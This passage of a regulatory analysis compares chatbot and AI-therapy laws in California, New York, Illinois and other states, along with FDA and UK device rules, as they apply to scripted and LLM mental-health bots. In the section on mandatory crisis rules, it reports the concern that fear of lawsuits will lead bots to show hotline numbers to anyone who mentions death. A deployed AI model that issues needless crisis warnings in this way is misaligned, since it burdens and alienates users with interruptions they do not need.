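California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, goes much further for users under 18. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator that determines a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm must give the child a direct route to 988 or a similar line, notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, or do both. The parental option does not apply if notification could put the child at risk of serious harm. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social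 media*, reports that operators will have to alert parents, but the text lets them choose the crisis line instead.

The law also requires reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the chatbot as a medical device. The same provision requires reasonable measures to stop it from encouraging children to rely on it for emotional support. A chatbot that asks children to come back every evening for a comforting exercise could easily break that rule.

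Most of these duties begin on 1 July 2027. Adam's Law also deletes SB 243's rules for known minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break, but does not delay that deletion. California bills normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, so the old rules appear to lapse six months before the new ones start.

#### Children in New York

New York's law on AI chatbots and minors, signed on 28 October 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). It bans 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature. Two of these bans would affect the designs discussed here (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

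One prohibited practice is asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions. The SAT bot's opening question, "How are you feeling?", seems to be one. The other is using information about a minor's health or personal life from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours before. A bot would apparently break the law if it avoided Protocol 11 on Tuesday because it remembered that the protocol had upset a 15-year-old on Monday. California's Adam's Law also requires memory to be off by default, but it handles this case better because it exempts information needed for a child's safety or for user preferences.

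The New York law targets generative AI, so it will not cover many scripted bots, but it also includes anything that meets the state's 2025 definition of an AI companion. Operators who want to keep the banned features for adults must check ages and cannot simply take a user's word. An anonymous bot would have to add an age check or drop the features for everyone.

| Law | In force | Trigger | What must follow |
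|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, therapy | 1 August 2025 | Offering therapy to the public | A licensed professional must conduct it |
| New York, AI companions | 5 November 2025 | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Referral to a crisis service |
| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Referral to a crisis service, counted in a yearly report |
| Tennessee SB 1580 | 1 July 2026 | AI presented as a licensed mental health professional | The operator must stop |
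| Oregon SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | Suicidal thoughts | An interruption with a crisis referral, and yearly filings |
| Washington HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including eating disorders | Crisis referral and yearly public reporting |
| New York, minors | 1 January 2027 | A user not shown to be an adult | No "unsafe" features |
| California SB 1119 | 1 July 2027 for most duties | Credible and imminent danger to a child | Notice to a linked parent or a direct route to a crisis line |

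Congress has passed no comparable law. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* explains that an executive order, unlike an act of Congress, does not override state law, so developers should assume that the state duties still apply.

### Whether a scripted bot is a companion

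The New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) covers systems that use AI or emotion-recognition algorithms and are designed to simulate a sustained, human-like relationship. To be covered, a system must simulate this relationship by retaining information from earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, asking unsolicited questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters.

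The 2021 SAT bot uses a trained emotion classifier, asks people how they feel, and discusses their troubles. But it probably falls outside the definition because it deletes users' messages at the end of each session. If its developers let it remember which exercises a user had declined, it would arguably retain preferences to personalise the conversation, which would remove the main reason for excluding it. The developers could still argue that a program that leads people through exercises does not simulate a relationship.

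The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that California's definition is slightly broader because it has no test for memory or unsolicited questions. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, including by having human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across several interactions. The exemptions cover uses such as customer service and video games, and none mentions wellness. Bass, Berry & Sims' *California Companion Chatbot Bill* says that purpose alone does not determine whether the law covers a bot without an exemption. A developer therefore can't rely on arguing that the bot only recommends exercises.

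California law is more likely to cover the SAT bot because it uses characters and empathetic wording, but less likely to because it starts afresh each time. There is a stronger argument that the law doesn't cover a bot that runs on a handwritten keyword list, because California defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and a fixed list arguably doesn't infer anything.

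Eichen and Leong report that laws in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any conversational AI service that is open to the public and primarily simulates human conversation, without requiring a relationship.

| Law | All-rules SAT bot | 2021 SAT bot with a classifier | 2026 SAT bot with an LLM and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, AI companions | Probably outside | Probably outside | Probably covered |
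| California SB 243 | Probably outside | Arguable | Probably covered |
| Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska | Arguable | Probably covered | Probably covered |

A court could read these definitions differently. They also apply according to the user's location, so two volunteers in Britain whose bot is open to Californians may be operators under SB 243. The duties towards adults are easy to meet, so meeting them is safer than arguing about the definition.

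### Whether it provides therapy

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (2025), in effect since 1 August 2025, bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation.

Illinois's ban covers therapy delivered with or without AI, so a developer can't avoid the ban by using only handwritten rules. The law also defines therapy broadly, including any service meant to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health, and an exercise for anxious people is meant to improve it.

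A scripted bot may fall under an exception for self-help materials that are available to the public and "do not purport to offer therapy". The on-screen wording therefore matters a great deal. "Try this grounding exercise" reads like a self-help book, whereas a bot that introduces itself as a coach for self-attachment therapy purports to offer therapy. Choosing exercises based on a user's answers may also weaken the case for the exception, since a self-help book does not do this.

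A clinic in Illinois that gives the bot to its patients must also consider the limits on licensed professionals, who may not let AI detect emotions or communicate therapeutically with clients. The 2021 SAT bot detects emotions and arguably communicates therapeutically, even though people reviewed every sentence it uses. The Act does not require a response to a crisis.

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. The laws differ in strength. Maine's law reserves therapy for licensed professionals (Hooper Lundy & Bookman, 2026), while Orrick's summary of Tennessee's law mentions only a ban on AI posing as a licensed professional. Colorado's law took effect on 12 August 2026 and also limits how licensed therapists may use AI, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral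 Health, 2026).

California's legislature passed a similar bill, SB 903. Its author wanted to let AI support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy, according to *As AI 'Therapists' Dish Out Advice* (Ibarra, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, according to *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026).

### When a wellness app becomes a medical device

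US law defines a medical device mainly by its intended use. Software is generally a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease or other condition, but not if it only encourages a healthy lifestyle, without any connection to a disease. The FDA infers the intention largely from the maker's claims, including those in advertisements and app stores. The same breathing exercise is therefore a wellness product if offered "to help you unwind" and a device if offered "to treat generalised anxiety disorder".

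The FDA's policy on mobile apps lists low-risk software that the agency does not intend to regulate actively. One example is an app that offers people with diagnosed anxiety or depression a "Skill of the Day" for coping. A scripted exercise bot looks similar to this app. If its maker claimed that the exercises treat depression, the bot would probably need FDA clearance, which the depression app Rejoyn received in 2024.

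Generative bots are harder to classify and test. On 6 November 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed a hypothetical LLM therapist prescribed to adults with major depression, along with riskier versions, such as one sold without a prescription. Members thought such devices might help people who cannot get care. They also stressed the need for good evidence, monitoring after release and a way to bring in a human when a patient is in danger. Their advice does not bind the FDA, which had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health at the time of the meeting.

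The FDA revised its general guidance on wellness products in January 2026, but in May, Olisaeloka and colleagues described the agency as still considering its approach to generative therapy bots.

Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, published guidance on digital mental health technology in February 2025. The guidance asks developers to state precisely what the product is for, who will use it and how. A product counts as a device if it has a medical purpose, such as treating a mental health condition, and its software does enough to achieve that purpose. A bot that selects exercises for someone's anxiety disorder might qualify, but a page of breathing instructions would not. The developer of a device must work out its risk class, which determines whether an outside body has to assess it before sale.

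Claiming that a chatbot treats a condition can therefore subject it to FDA regulation and disqualify it from the self-help exception in Illinois. The Illinois Act has no exception for FDA-cleared devices.

Advice from professional bodies carries no penalties but can influence what courts and buyers consider reasonable. In a November 2025 health advisory, the American Psychological Association warned people not to use generative chatbots and wellness apps as a substitute for a qualified professional. It also urged lawmakers to stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals, which Tennessee has since done.

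### The dispute over mandatory crisis rules

Supporters of fixed rules want minimum standards that every company must meet. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law on minors in the state assembly, described it as "raising the floor yet again". The case for such rules is strongest for crisis contacts, because many tested apps left them out and a developer can add them in an afternoon. Some companies accept such rules. Lecher reports, for example, that OpenAI supported Adam's Law.

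One objection is that the rules will make bots give hotline numbers to anyone who mentions death. The penalties do encourage this, since a missed crisis can lead to a lawsuit and a false alarm rarely will. If fear of being sued leads a developer to treat a miss as 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, rather than 50 times, the bot will flag messages with an estimated crisis risk of about 0.1% instead of 2%, and users will see many more needless warnings.

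False alarms from the detector do harm, but the developer controls much of it. New York's AI companion law and SB 243 require a referral but do not require the bot to end the conversation. A short question with contacts underneath satisfies the referral duty and does little harm when the detector is wrong. Oregon's requirement to interrupt the conversation leaves less room for a gentle reply.

Critics also fear that the cost of complying will drive out small or free services. The American Innovators Network argues that a bill related to Adam's Law would burden startups disproportionately, and the Children's Advocacy Institute argues that it is too weak, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, *AB 2023*. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2025 because it might have led to a total ban on chatbots for minors, according to Newsday.

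Woebot shut down its app in June 2025, before any of the laws in the table took effect, so the closure isn't evidence that crisis rules close services, though it is sometimes read as a sign of regulatory uncertainty. Regulation could more plausibly close services for children. Adam's Law requires risk assessments, parental controls and limits on session length, although it exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from independent audits until 2032. Two volunteers running a bot would probably exclude minors rather than meet these requirements. Some children who would have used their bot may then lie about their age or turn to a less careful one.

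Another complaint is that the wording is vague. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse that New York's law on minors does not make clear where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins."

### What the laws leave open

Neither New York's AI companion law nor SB 243 states what share of crises a detector must catch, so a developer can't tell from either text whether a word list that misses 60% of them is good enough. New York's law calls for reasonable efforts but, according to Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws*, doesn't explain what is reasonable beyond referring users to help. SB 243 requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but doesn't name any.

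California's yearly reports will not settle that question either, because operators count referrals, not missed crises. An operator using the example detector from the section on detection would report 2,093 referrals. It would report the same number if the detector had flagged that many harmless messages and missed every crisis.

Neither law requires a human to be available. A bot with no staff can comply by giving a crisis line number, and it doesn't have to check that the number works where the user is or that anyone answered. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in healthcare, but that is a broader duty than having someone ready to take over a chat.

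The crisis duties in both laws also cover only suicide and self-harm, so Woebot's and Wysa's replies to the supposed victim of child abuse in the BBC's test would not have violated those duties.
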